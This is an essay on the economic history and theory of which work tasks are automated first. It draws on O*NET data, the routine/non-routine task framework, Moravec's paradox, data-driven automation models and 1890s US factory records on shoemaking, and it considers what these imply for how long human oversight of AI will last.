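# The order in which work tasks are automated: historical evidence, AI, and the automation of oversight

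## Tasks, occupations and what an order of automation means

Automation means that a machine or program does a task that a person did before. The person's job may then disappear or continue with different tasks. Machines took over some kinds of work long before others. Manufacturers mechanised manual tasks first, according to IZA World of Labor's *How is new technology changing job design?*, a survey of the research, and from the 1970s computers took over many routine clerical tasks. AI systems now write text, analyse data and produce software, work that often requires a degree, while plumbers still do most of their work by hand. Economists disagree about whether this continues the earlier order or reverses it. The answer also matters for predicting how long people will keep doing jobs that consist of checking other work, including the work of AI.

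### Why economists study tasks

A task is a single activity within a job, such as reconciling an account or tightening a bolt. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines seldom take over the whole bundle at once. IZA World of Labor gives the example of nursing. Bedside machines now monitor patients and dispense medicine, which nurses used to do, but nurses still talk and respond to patients. A count of nurses would not show this change.

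Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, use the smartphone to make the same point about production. Someone or something has to design the phone, make the chip and battery, assemble the parts, control the quality and get the product into shops. An employer can give assembly to craft workers, low-skill workers, people working alongside computerised equipment, or robots, and new technology changes which of these makes sense. Earlier economic models could not represent this change because they assumed that all technology makes workers or capital more productive. In those models, even technology favouring skilled workers always raised the real pay of unskilled ones. A model built from tasks can also represent machines replacing workers.

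Estimates of automation risk also depend heavily on whether the unit is the occupation or the task. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) recounts the best-known case. Frey and Osborne rated 702 US occupations as wholes and put 47% at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn assessed the tasks within occupations and put the high-risk share at between 9 and 14% across OECD countries. Both are forecasts, so the gap alone doesn't show which is right.

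Most of this research takes its tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a version with 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Much of the information comes from people who do the jobs and from occupational experts, and O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that 912 occupations have such data. Each task is either core or supplemental. According to O\*NET's *Task Statements*, a core task must have a relevance of at least 67% and an average importance of at least 3.0.

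O\*NET's entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 tasks, 13 of them core. Preparing payroll scores 93 out of 100 for importance but is classed as supplemental rather than core, because it is relevant to too few clerks. One core task, with a score of 87, is operating "10-key calculators, typewriters, and copy machines", which suggests that the wording is out of date. When O\*NET asked these clerks how automated their job was, 21% answered "highly" and 35% "not at all". The entry evidently averages across clerks with very different equipment, or at least very different ideas of what counts as automated.

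### Kinds of task

Manual tasks mainly involve using the body, cognitive tasks mainly involve handling information, and interpersonal tasks mainly involve dealing with people. Many tasks mix these, so classifying them takes some judgement. For example, a nurse changing a dressing works with their hands while reassuring the patient.

Tasks on either side of this distinction can be routine or non-routine. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Their examples include watching the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Fitting a windscreen is routine there because each car arrives in the same position, but it would not be routine at the roadside. A task is non-routine when nobody understands the procedure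 well enough to write it down, a difficulty the philosopher Michael Polanyi described with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

A task can be non-routine in this sense even if most adults do it without much thought. The paper's examples include driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

Software has since learned to read handwriting from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. It is better to keep the 2003 meaning of "routine" and say that machines now do some non-routine tasks, such as this one. If "routine" came to mean "whatever machines can do", the claim that machines take routine tasks first would be true by definition, and no evidence could count against it.

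### Automation, assistance and exposure

Technology can also help with a task without taking it over. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, call this augmentation, where the technology makes people more productive or lets them do things they otherwise could not. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which helps the worker, who still does the drilling. Technology can also create new tasks, as computer-assisted design did.

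These effects can oppose each other. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12% and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5%. It is therefore of little use to say that a technology "affects" an occupation without saying how.

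Whether a program automates a task or assists with it also depends on how broadly the task is defined. If a program drafts a reminder letter and a clerk corrects it, the program has automated the drafting but assisted with the letter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) matched data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to 17,925 occupation-task records from O\*NET. Of those records, 2,347 received labels for AI use, 1,626 as augmentation and 721 as automation. A finer or coarser list of tasks could well have given a different split.

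Exposure is a score for how much a technology applies to a task or occupation. Mouchel and colleagues count a task as exposed if access to a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. This definition doesn't specify what happens to the worker. If a clerk could post invoices in half the time, the employer might cut the clerk's hours, take on twice as many customers, or decide not to buy the software. Other researchers measure exposure differently. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes a study that counts a task as exposed when its description closely matches the text of a patent.

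### Execution and oversight

An execution task, such as welding, produces a piece of work. An oversight role, such as weld inspector, is a job, or part of one, that produces a judgement on the work of other people or machines by inspecting, reviewing, auditing, approving, monitoring or supervising it.

Many jobs combine oversight with other tasks. Checking figures, postings and documents for errors is the second most important core task of bookkeeping clerks in O\*NET, with an importance score of 92. Clerks may also check transactions that other workers recorded, according to the job description, and 38% of clerks report high or very high responsibility for other workers' results. Counting only jobs with titles such as "auditor" and "inspector" would therefore miss much of the oversight that workers do.

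Oversight includes the same kinds of tasks as other work. Checking a machined part against a gauge is routine. Judging whether a company has been honest about its bad debts is non-routine, and explaining that judgement to the finance director is interpersonal. The general history of automation may therefore hold lessons for oversight, though this needs to be checked against evidence.

### Three orders that need not agree

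The order in which tasks are automated can mean three things. The order of capability is the sequence in which machines become able to do tasks. The order of adoption is the sequence in which employers hand tasks to machines. The order of job loss is the sequence in which employment falls in the affected occupations.

An invented clerk at an invented wholesaler shows how far these can drift apart. The clerk has five tasks.

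| Task | Kind | Machine able to do it from | Firm hands it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting supplier invoices to the ledger | Routine cognitive, execution | 1995 | 2016 |
| Reconciling the ledger with the bank statement | Routine cognitive, execution | 2000 | 2010 |
| Checking the sales staff's entries before the books close | Cognitive, partly routine, oversight | 2023 | Not yet |
| Phoning customers who are late to pay | Interpersonal, execution | 2025 | 2026 |
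| Carrying cash and cheques to the bank | Non-routine manual, execution | Not yet | Never |

(Reconciling is a borderline case. The clerk hunts for errors, but the product is a corrected ledger that someone else can then judge, so it belongs with execution.)

Software can do the posting first, but the firm automates reconciling six years before posting, because its bank starts to offer reconciling software for free while suppliers still send paper invoices. Software can also check entries before it can handle a phone call, but the owner automates the calls first, since a clumsy reminder does little harm. The clerk keeps doing the checking because the firm's lender wants a named person to sign off the accounts. The trips to the bank stop in 2021, when customers give up cash and cheques. A researcher who saw only the clerk's diary might mistake this for automation, although no machine took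 over the task.

None of the five rows has a date for job loss, because firms dismiss people, not tasks. The clerk stays employed as the wholesaler grows, but spends more of the day checking the posting software's work. The wholesaler also employs a packer in its warehouse. A machine that can pack the firm's boxes appears in 2022, the firm buys it in 2023, and the packer's job ends that year. The packer is therefore the first to lose a job, even though machines could post invoices 27 years before they could pack the boxes.

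Real data show similar gaps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* found at least one AI-exposed task in 93% of 872 occupations, but at least one task that AI actually carried out in only 64%. The gap is wider for individual tasks. Mouchel and colleagues report that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match showed use of Claude. That figure understates adoption because it leaves out tasks with little traffic and covers only one company's products, and people may be using other AI tools for the remaining tasks. Still, this unmeasured use would have to be large to close the gap.

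Even people who know AI well have misjudged how its capabilities would translate into job losses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, as ITPro's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pours cold water on AI jobs apocalypse claims* reports.

### Why the order matters for AI safety

Plans for the safe use of AI often rely on a person who checks what the system does. The European Union law on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. For some systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily features, at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing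 and border control. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in one annex of the law and 2 August 2028 for those in another. These safeguards depend on competent people still doing the checking on those dates and afterwards. By then, employers may have passed much of it to software, and the named overseer may no longer be in the habit of checking. Automating execution tasks can also weaken oversight, because checkers often learn their trade by doing the work first. IZA World of Labor warns that automating assembly work removes the hands-on experience that future supervisors would draw on. The legal duty to keep a person in place also gives employers a reason to automate oversight later than the technology allows.

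### The two claims

One claim, here called the sequence claim, is that automation has moved from manual work to routine cognitive work and then to other cognitive work. Bianchini and Coroama give the standard version, in which mechanisation and later the assembly line took over physical tasks, computers took over routine cognitive and manual ones, and from the 2010s machine learning moved into non-routine cognitive activities such as classification and prediction. They summarise earlier literature, so their account states the claim more than it tests it. The stages also overlap. In the patent study that Kellogg Insight describes, cognitive tasks became steadily more exposed from the mid-twentieth century, while manual tasks remained the most exposed overall.

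The reversal claim is that AI automates work in the opposite order from earlier technologies. OECD's *AI and Employment* contrasts AI, which has mostly reached high-skilled white-collar occupations, with earlier technologies that took over routine tasks from lower-skilled workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) draws much the same contrast. Many people explain the difference by Moravec's paradox, the claim that what people find hard is often easy for computers, and vice versa. Bryan Seegmiller, one of the economists behind the patent study, expects "a reversal of previous trends" in the demand for labour, though his expectation rests on a model's projection for the next five to ten years.

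It is unclear what AI is supposed to have reversed. Seegmiller also calls the shift "a 50-year trend in the making", which suggests a continuation. Autor and colleagues had already described "an important reversal" in 2003, meaning that computers were replacing clerks, whereas nineteenth-century technology had raised the demand for them. If the sequence claim is correct, AI's arrival in non-routine cognitive work is the next stage of the same sequence. The reversal would then be in who is affected, with better-paid and better-educated workers now affected first.

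A stronger version of the reversal claim is that, at the level of tasks, AI is taking over non-routine cognitive work while people keep much of the non-routine manual work, which earlier machines could not do. This could be true of what AI can do but false of which jobs are lost, so each kind of evidence should be used only for the order of automation it can measure.

The two claims suggest different orders for the automation of oversight. If manual work generally goes first, machines should replace the inspector who handles parts or walks a building site before the reviewer who reads contracts. Under the strong reversal claim, they should replace the contract reviewer first, at least where the inspector's work is non-routine.

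## Theories of why some tasks are automated before others

Economists and AI researchers have given four main explanations for why some tasks are automated before others: the relative cost of machines and workers, whether anyone can write the task down as rules, how long the skills involved have been evolving, and how much data a machine can learn from. Some of these explanations complement each other. Relative cost explains when an employer will buy a machine, while the other three explain why some machines are cheap and others are expensive or don't exist.

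### Relative cost

The economist Joseph Zeira set out an influential model in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, give a later version that is easy to state. The economy has a list of tasks, and either a worker or a machine can do each one, once somebody has invented the machine. A worker produces one unit of output and costs the wage, *w*. A machine for task *j* also produces one unit, but it takes *k*(*j*) units of capital and wears out within a single period. Its owner has to recover that capital plus interest, so *R* stands for one plus the interest rate. A producer uses the machine only if

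*R* × *k*(*j*) ≤ *w*

In a related 2018 model by Acemoglu and Restrepo, workers are more productive at some tasks than at others, so the right-hand side becomes the wage divided by the worker's output in that task. The producer therefore compares the cost of one unit made by a machine with the cost of one unit made by a person.

| Task | Machine | Machine's cost per unit | Worker | Worker's cost per unit |
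|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a box | $60,000 a year for 200,000 boxes | $0.30 | $18 an hour, 40 boxes an hour | $0.45 |
| Preparing a payslip | $6,000 a year for 12,000 payslips | $0.50 | $24 an hour, 6 payslips an hour | $4.00 |
| Clearing a blocked drain | $150,000 a year for 500 drains | $300 | $40 an hour, 2 hours a drain | $80 |

The firm buys the packing machine and the payroll software but keeps the plumber until a drain robot costs less than $40,000 a year. If all wages were two-thirds lower and machines cost the same, packing a box by hand would cost $0.15, and the firm would keep the packer. A payslip would cost $1.33 by hand, so the software would still be cheaper. A low-wage country could therefore computerise its payrolls before it mechanises its packing, which is not the usual sequence. The choice also depends on the firm's size, since a firm that needs only 1,000 payslips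 a year would pay $6 for each one with the software and would keep its clerk.

Zeira's model implies the same for whole countries, with producers adopting labour-saving machines only where productivity, and therefore the wage, is high enough. Automation can also encourage more automation. As Nakamura and Zeira explain, the people in the remaining tasks work with more capital, which raises their productivity and wages, and higher wages make the next machine worth buying.

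This theory is weak at predicting the order of automation because it takes the cost of each machine as given. Nakamura and Zeira number the tasks from the cheapest to mechanise to the most expensive, so automation follows that order by construction. The inequality explains well why firms don't buy some existing machines, but it can't explain why a drain robot would cost so much more than payroll software.

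### Explicit rules

Autor and colleagues argued in 2003 that some tasks are automated before others because a machine is cheap to build when someone can write down everything it has to do. They start from the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards. Like the loom, a computer follows stored instructions exactly, with an instruction for every contingency, and works on symbols, such as numbers, that stand for other things.

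Machines had long been replacing people in repetitive manual work, and computers continued this because they can follow instructions. Computers can also process symbols, so they took over calculating and recording in offices from bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. The theory therefore predicts that machines take over routine manual tasks first and routine cognitive tasks once computing is cheap, while people keep the non-routine manual and cognitive tasks.

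Autor later called the reason for this limit Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher's remark that people know more than they can tell. Polanyi's example was driving, a skill that even a thorough study of how cars work cannot replace. A programmer who interviews a good driver will learn the rules of the road, but not how the driver can tell that a pedestrian is about to step out.

The 2003 paper puts the argument into a short equation:

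*Q* = (*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)<sup>1−β</sup> × *L*<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>

*Q* is output, *L*<sub>R</sub> is routine labour, *C* is computer capital, *L*<sub>N</sub> is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers are added together because they can do the same task, so cheaper computers lower the pay for routine work. Non-routine labour multiplies the result, so people in non-routine work become more productive as computers spread. If β is one half, quadrupling routine input doubles what an extra hour of non-routine work adds to output.

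Autor and colleagues expected computers to raise the demand for people who respond to discrepancies and who coordinate and manage others' work. On this theory, automating execution tasks should create more work for overseers, at least those whose judgement nobody can write down. US job records from the 1970s onward do show workers moving from routine tasks into non-routine cognitive ones.

A firm can sometimes get around the limit by changing the task. The same paper notes that cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers did, although they could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation. Someone who correctly judged that computers could not check signatures could therefore still have been wrong to conclude that the teller's job was safe from automation.

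The larger problem is that the theory describes the computers of its time. Autor and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that computers needed explicit instructions "at present" and mentioning pattern-recognising software still under development. Others assumed the constraint would last. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Frey and Osborne, who predicted in 2013 that computerisation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency, which generative AI proved wrong.

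### Moravec's paradox

AI researchers had noticed a different pattern. In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He argued that this was because animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people are so good at sensing and moving that they don't notice the difficulty, and they find reasoning hard because they are still bad at it.

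Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks a skill's evolutionary age only partly explains why it is hard to automate. Communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have helped an animal survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication fails the second because communicating well brought little advantage among animals that were all bad at it, and the reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first.

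Erdil's argument compares brains with AI systems. Erdil estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes. The genome can therefore store the brain's design and its way of learning, but not a person's skills, which each person has to learn. By age 30, a brain has performed something like 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computation in training, and much more data, but still did worse than people at many tasks. Erdil concludes that the brain must learn some things by better methods, and that its advantage over AI should be largest where evolution had the most time and the most reason to improve those methods. These figures are rough, and Erdil calls the picture speculative.

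The evolutionary argument gives a rule for predicting which tasks AI will take over first. Skills that evolution has worked on heavily vary little between people, and people tend to call a task easy when nobody is much better at it than they are. So the wider the gap between an average person and the best, after equal training, the earlier AI should take over the task. Erdil expects AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and writing novels and music before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Working in person doesn't protect teachers and pharmacists, because their jobs require little dexterity. AI should also be able to do much of senior management early, but Erdil expects people to keep the posts for legal and social reasons while AI does more of the thinking. The same could happen in many oversight roles.

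Physical skills can vary a lot between people too. Very few people could become Olympic gymnasts however long they trained. A defender of the rule can reply that gymnastics is recent and walking is old, but plumbing is then hard to classify, because it combines recent skills, such as soldering a joint, with very old ones, such as reaching behind a boiler and finding the valve by touch. The rule seems to work better for the parts of a task than for a whole trade, and anyone applying it has to choose the parts before seeing what machines can do. Otherwise the rule would fit any result.

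### Why mechanisation is not a counterexample

Moravec's paradox is about perceiving and moving in surroundings that change, so it is consistent with machines taking over manual work long before they could play chess. A power loom repeats the same motions on threads that are always in the same place. Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's observation that control of the environment can substitute for flexibility, and nineteenth-century factories relied heavily on such control.

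Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, describe an American factory that made men's shoes. Steam drove 80 of its 173 tasks, including nailing heels and buffing. People still sorted the leather, which needed only a good eye. A traditional shoemaker spent 54 minutes carving each customer a pair of lasts, the wooden forms around which workers shape a shoe. The factory bought ready-made lasts in standard sizes and used them for thousands of pairs of shoes. It stopped fitting shoes to individual feet, so no machine took over that skill.

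Some tasks in the factory stayed manual for reasons other than their difficulty for machines. Workers still cut out some parts with knives and scissors rather than steam-powered presses, and cost may well explain this better than difficulty does. An example from one kind of shoe can illustrate the argument but not prove it. A machine of that period that could handle irregular objects in an unfamiliar place would be a real counterexample.

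### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would measure how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, and plot the two against each other. Narayanan thinks AI researchers see a negative relationship because they ignore tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. Measuring an image's brightness is easy for both, so nobody finds it interesting, and predicting stock prices is hard for both, so it gets little serious attention. The remaining tasks are either easier for people, like football, or easier for machines, like searching the web, so the two kinds of difficulty look opposed.

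Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, such as a 1970s system that planned how to stack blocks, worked only in narrow settings with complete rules. Reasoning about open-ended problems takes common sense, which believers in the paradox consider hard for AI. Abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill. Computer vision, once a standard example of a hard problem, improved abruptly around 2012. Robotics could improve just as abruptly, so Narayanan considers the paradox false comfort for anyone who thinks physical jobs are safe.

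*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* reaches the milder conclusion that what is easy for people and what is easy for computers are poorly aligned rather than opposite, so one is a bad guide to the other.

A defender has a fairly good reply about the choice of tasks, which is that only the work people do for pay matters for employment, not every conceivable task. Many paid tasks that were easy for both people and machines, such as adding up columns of figures, were automated decades ago, and tasks that nobody can do were never jobs. The negative relationship could be real among the tasks that remain. But if machines have already taken the tasks that were easy for both, the rest will tend to show a negative relationship whether or not evolution had anything to do with it.

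Surgery still doesn't fit the aphorism, since it is hard for both people and machines. It does fit Erdil's version, which sorts tasks by their evolutionary history and not by how hard they feel. Researchers could in principle test that version by measuring how much people vary at a task before any machine can do it. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) comes closest to a systematic sample. It used AI models to rate about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on this variation and three other factors, but it did not measure how well people or machines actually perform.

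The vision example is weaker evidence against Moravec's paradox than it seems. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, as Erdil points out, but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Moravec would have expected that order, and his paradox never implied that tasks that were hard for computers would stay hard. But it did not indicate when computer vision would improve. The paradox seems a reasonable rule of thumb for sensing and moving, but a poor one for how difficult tasks are to automate in general.

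### Learning from data

Narayanan suggests that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning quick and accurate ways to tell good answers from bad ones, rather than by anything to do with biology. A chess program can play millions of games and learn from each result, but there is no way to find out immediately which of a million legal arguments are sound.

This points to an explanation based on how current AI systems learn. Developers can show a system many examples of a task with the right answers, as they did with handwriting, and adjust it until its answers match. These examples can come from the recorded work of people who can't explain their skill. Developers can also let the system make its own attempts and reward the ones that score well. Neither method requires anyone to state the rules, which removes much of the obstacle that Polanyi described.

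Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build this into an economic model. A machine's output in task *i*, written ψ<sub>i</sub>, rises with the data available for that task. If *r* is the price of a unit of capital and ψ<sub>L</sub> is a worker's output, then a firm uses the machine when

*r* / ψ<sub>i</sub> < *w* / ψ<sub>L</sub>

The earlier cost comparison applies here too, except that data now determines how expensive the machine is. A task can be automated once enough data has built up, even if wages and the price of computing haven't changed.

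The data used to automate a task comes from people doing it. Farboodi and colleagues mention call transcripts, a law firm's cases and recordings of professionals using their computers, and in their model workers end up training their own replacements. Data from one task can also improve machines at similar tasks, so automation spreads among them. In one version of the model, a tightly linked core of data-rich sectors automates quickly while the rest of the economy still depends on people. The model is abstract and does not rank real occupations, so it does not show that office work belongs to the core and the manual trades to the rest.

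Complete automation is slow even where the model predicts it. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power law. If it fell in proportion to 1/time, for example, it would halve between years 10 and 20, then take another 20 years to halve again. Machines can do these last tasks, but people keep them because machines would cost more.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds the cost of checking. Older automation required someone to specify the task in detail. With AI, a task can be automated safely when two conditions hold:

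*c*<sub>A</sub> < *w* and *c*<sub>H</sub> < *B*

The AI's cost of doing the task, *c*<sub>A</sub>, must be below the wage, and the human cost of checking the result, *c*<sub>H</sub>, must be below some limit *B*. Nobody needs to understand how the system arrived at its answer. Mathematical proofs and protein structures suit AI well because they are much easier to check than to fully understand. The paper's warning example is thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. Firms may still automate tasks they can't check cheaply, so the limit on checking costs is a better guide to what they should automate first than to what they will.

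The data explanation implies that oversight is easy to automate in some ways and hard in others. Reviewers' work provides good training examples because each file comes with a verdict. But a system trained on those verdicts also copies the reviewers' mistakes, and to do better it needs data on which verdicts were wrong. A bank eventually learns which of its approved loans went unpaid, while an inspector who misses a cracked beam may never hear about it. Machines should therefore learn to approve loans well before they learn to find rare hazards.

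### Where the predictions differ

The table applies each theory to the main task of five workers.

| Worker and task | Relative cost | Explicit rules | Moravec and Erdil | Learning from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver: repeated motions at a loom | Early, because output is large and uniform | Early | Early, because the setting is controlled | No prediction, since a loom needs no training data |
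| Payroll clerk: calculating pay | Early, once computers are cheap | Early, but after the weaver | Early, because arithmetic is a recent skill | Early, though written rules are enough |
| Mathematician: proving theorems | Depends on the price of AI | Last, if ever | Early | Early, because proofs are checkable |
| Plumber: repairs in unfamiliar buildings | Late, because every job differs | Late | Late | Late, because few records exist |
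| Safety inspector: finding and judging hazards | Late where sites are small and varied | Early for checklists, late for judgement | Early for reading reports, late for searching a site | Early where outcomes are known, late for rare accidents |

All four theories predict that plumbers will keep their work for a long time, so plumbing doesn't help to choose between them. Mathematics is a much better test, because AI systems now discover new proofs, which the explicit-rules theory would not have predicted. That theory could still be right about the computers of the 1980s. Mathematics doesn't help to choose between Moravec's explanation and the one based on learning from data, since proving theorems is a recent skill in evolutionary terms and proofs are also easy to check.

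Recognising objects in photographs is a better test of whether a skill's evolutionary age or the supply of data matters more. The skill is ancient, but examples of it are plentiful, and machines learned it while they still could not do plumbing. This suggests that enough data can offset the advantage evolution gave humans. Legal judgement is a recent skill with slow and unreliable feedback. Erdil's rule therefore predicts that contract review will be automated early. If data and checking matter more, the timing depends on whether anyone records which clauses later caused trouble, and the review of routine leases could be automated many years before the review of unusual mergers.

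## Factory records from the 1890s: which hand tasks were mechanised

In 1894 the US Congress told the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll D. Wright, to find out how machinery affected workers and the cost of production. Congress considered the work urgent because the men who knew the old methods were "fast passing away". Wright's staff took five years to produce the report, *Hand and Machine Labor*, which appeared in 1899 in two volumes of almost 1,600 pages. It records manufacturing task by task, in more detail than most modern statistics. Wright thought nobody could add up its figures, and economic historians hardly used them until Atack and colleagues digitised the tables.

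### How Wright's staff collected the records

The report pairs producers who made the same product, one by hand and the other with machines. The products are very specific, such as a dozen 14-tooth steel garden rakes. For every task, the staff recorded what the worker did, the tools and source of power used, how long it took and what it cost in wages. They also noted which machine tasks did the same work as each hand task, so readers can trace a hand task into the factory.

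The staff began with large factories, where they copied figures from the books and payrolls and questioned managers and foremen. Hand production was harder to find. For about a quarter of the products, they found workshops still using the old methods. For most of the others, they tracked down people who had once made them by hand, and one of the hand records goes back to 1813. They then scaled the times in each pair of hand and machine records to the same quantity of goods.

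The terms "hand" and "machine" are imprecise. Hand workers used saws, files and knitting needles, and factory workers still did many tasks with the same simple tools. Wright thought the division of labour mattered as much as the machinery, because each factory worker made only a small part of the product.

The report contains 672 pairs, 626 of them in manufacturing. Atack and colleagues used 610 of these in their 2019 analysis, with 7,152 hand tasks and 12,473 machine tasks. They count a task as mechanised if steam or water power drove the equipment. This is a weaker condition than automation, because someone usually still had to operate the machine. In a shoe factory, a trimming machine cut away surplus leather with a fast-moving blade, but a worker held the unfinished shoe upside down against it and turned it by hand, and a small slip could ruin the shoe. The worker still did the seeing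 and handling, the skills Moravec considered hardest for machines.

### The shoe factory

In one of these comparisons, the staff matched a modern men's shoe factory, which made 1,500 pairs of shoes in 173 tasks, with a shoemaker who made a single pair in 72 tasks. Even in the modern factory, steam drove only 80 tasks, fewer than half.

The factory was still far quicker. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time and Labor Costs in Manufacturing 100 Pairs of Shoes, 1923* (1924), a hundred pairs took 1,831 hours and 40 minutes by hand in 1863, and 236 hours and 6 minutes by machine in 1895. The labour cost fell from $458.19 to $59.55, so an hour of labour cost about 25 cents in both years. In this case the factory saved money by using fewer hours, not by paying less for each hour, though a dollar did not buy the same amount in 1863 as in 1895.

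The hand tasks changed in different ways. Skiving, which means thinning the leather where two pieces overlap, remained a single task, but a powered machine now held the knife. Choosing the leather went from one task to eight, because the factory no longer cut a whole pair from one hide and had to match the pieces by look and feel. The shoemaker had used two kinds of awl to fix the shank, which stiffens the arch, and to attach the outsole. In the factory, a heavy sewing machine did both at once. Standard sizes made it unnecessary to trace each customer's foot, but the factory needed people for a new task, firing the steam engine.

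### Six kinds of change

Atack and colleagues sorted the tasks for all 610 products in this way. The percentages below are averages across products.

| Change from hand to machine production | Example in shoemaking | Share of hand tasks | Share of machine tasks | Machine tasks using steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task stayed one task | Skiving | 67% | 46% | 44% |
| One task became several | Choosing leather | 13% | 15% | 56% |
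| Several tasks became one | Attaching the outsole | 11% | 4% | 76% |
| Several tasks became several others | | 4% | 2% | 59% |
| Task disappeared | Tracing the foot | 4% | | |
| Task was new | Firing the steam engine | | 33% | 36% |

Two-thirds of hand tasks kept a single counterpart in the factory and only about 4% vanished, so the switch to machines mostly changed how people did tasks and seldom made them unnecessary. Factories used steam most often where they had merged several hand tasks into one. This is a problem for forecasts made by listing existing tasks and judging whether a machine could do each one. Someone who had done this with the shoemaker's 72 tasks in 1863 could easily have missed the merged tasks, and the list would not have included the new ones.

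### Which activities machines could do

A later paper by the same economists, *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022), gives some idea of which hand tasks were suited to machines. They took the main verb, such as "cutting" or "marking", from the description of each hand task. A member of their team who knew the history of technology then sorted the verbs, without looking at Wright's report, by whether mechanising that activity was technically feasible anywhere in the world by 1900.

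The most common activities in the feasible group were cutting, sewing, smoothing, stitching and conveying. In the other group they were making, overseeing, putting, finishing and marking. The feasible activities are repetitive, while the others vary from case to case and depend on judgement. This split resembles the later distinction between routine and non-routine tasks, but it doesn't test that distinction independently, because the expert already knew which machines people had invented. Verbs such as "making" and "putting" are also vague.

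The sorting allows a rough comparison of what machines could do with what factories used them for. The 2022 paper covers 4,405 operations that the staff could match between hand and machine production, where an operation is a task or a small group of tasks. About 82% involved a feasible activity, but factories used power for only 55%. Allowing for the 5% that used power despite an "infeasible" verb, roughly 32% of operations were of a kind that machines could do somewhere but that these factories still did without power. The 32% is uncertain because "cutting" covers everything from slicing cloth to shaping steel. Wright's staff had looked for the most advanced factories, so the gap was probably wider elsewhere. Cost is an obvious explanation, but the report gives only labour costs, so it can't show whether employers mechanised the tasks for which machines were cheapest.

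### How much time power saved

Atack and colleagues measured productivity by the time needed to make a fixed quantity of a product. The natural logarithm of machine time divided by hand time averaged −1.96 across products. This corresponds to a ratio of about 0.14 (*e*<sup>−1.96</sup>), so goods that took 100 hours to make by hand took about 14 by machine.

Steam cannot take the credit for all of this, because many tasks without steam also became faster. To separate the two, the 2022 paper compares powered and unpowered operations within the same product:

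ln(machine time / hand time) = *b* + λ × *M*

Here *M* is 1 if the operation used steam or water power and 0 otherwise, and λ is the effect of power. The term *b* stands for everything else that differed between the workshop and the factory, and it varies with the product and with how the hand and machine tasks matched up. The estimate of λ is −1.037, so power cut the time by a further 65%.

The left-hand side averaged −1.761 for these operations. Since 55.2% of them used power, power explains (1.037 × 0.552) / 1.761, or about a third, of the gap between hand and machine production. The same numbers imply that an average operation took about 11% of the time it took by hand if it used power, and about 30% if it didn't. Moving a task into a factory therefore made it more than three times as fast, even without power.

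Nearly all the power came from steam. In the 2019 analysis, which covers only tasks that stayed single tasks, steam was associated with a 68% reduction in time and water with a 30% reduction. The reduction was probably smaller for water because its flow varied with the seasons.

These estimates could exaggerate the effect of power, because owners had most reason to buy machines for the tasks where they expected to save the most time. Atack and colleagues tried to correct for this by using only the differences in power use associated with the sorted verbs, since owners could not choose whether an activity such as cutting was one that machines could do. On this estimate, power cut the time by 53% and explains about a quarter of the gap. The margin of error includes the original estimate, so "a quarter to a third" is a fair summary.

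Specialisation seems to explain a good part of the rest. The average worker did 49% of the operations in a hand workshop and 9% in a factory. In the 2022 paper, two measures of the division of labour account for about 16% of the gap in time, although this is a correlation and other differences between workshops and factories could explain it.

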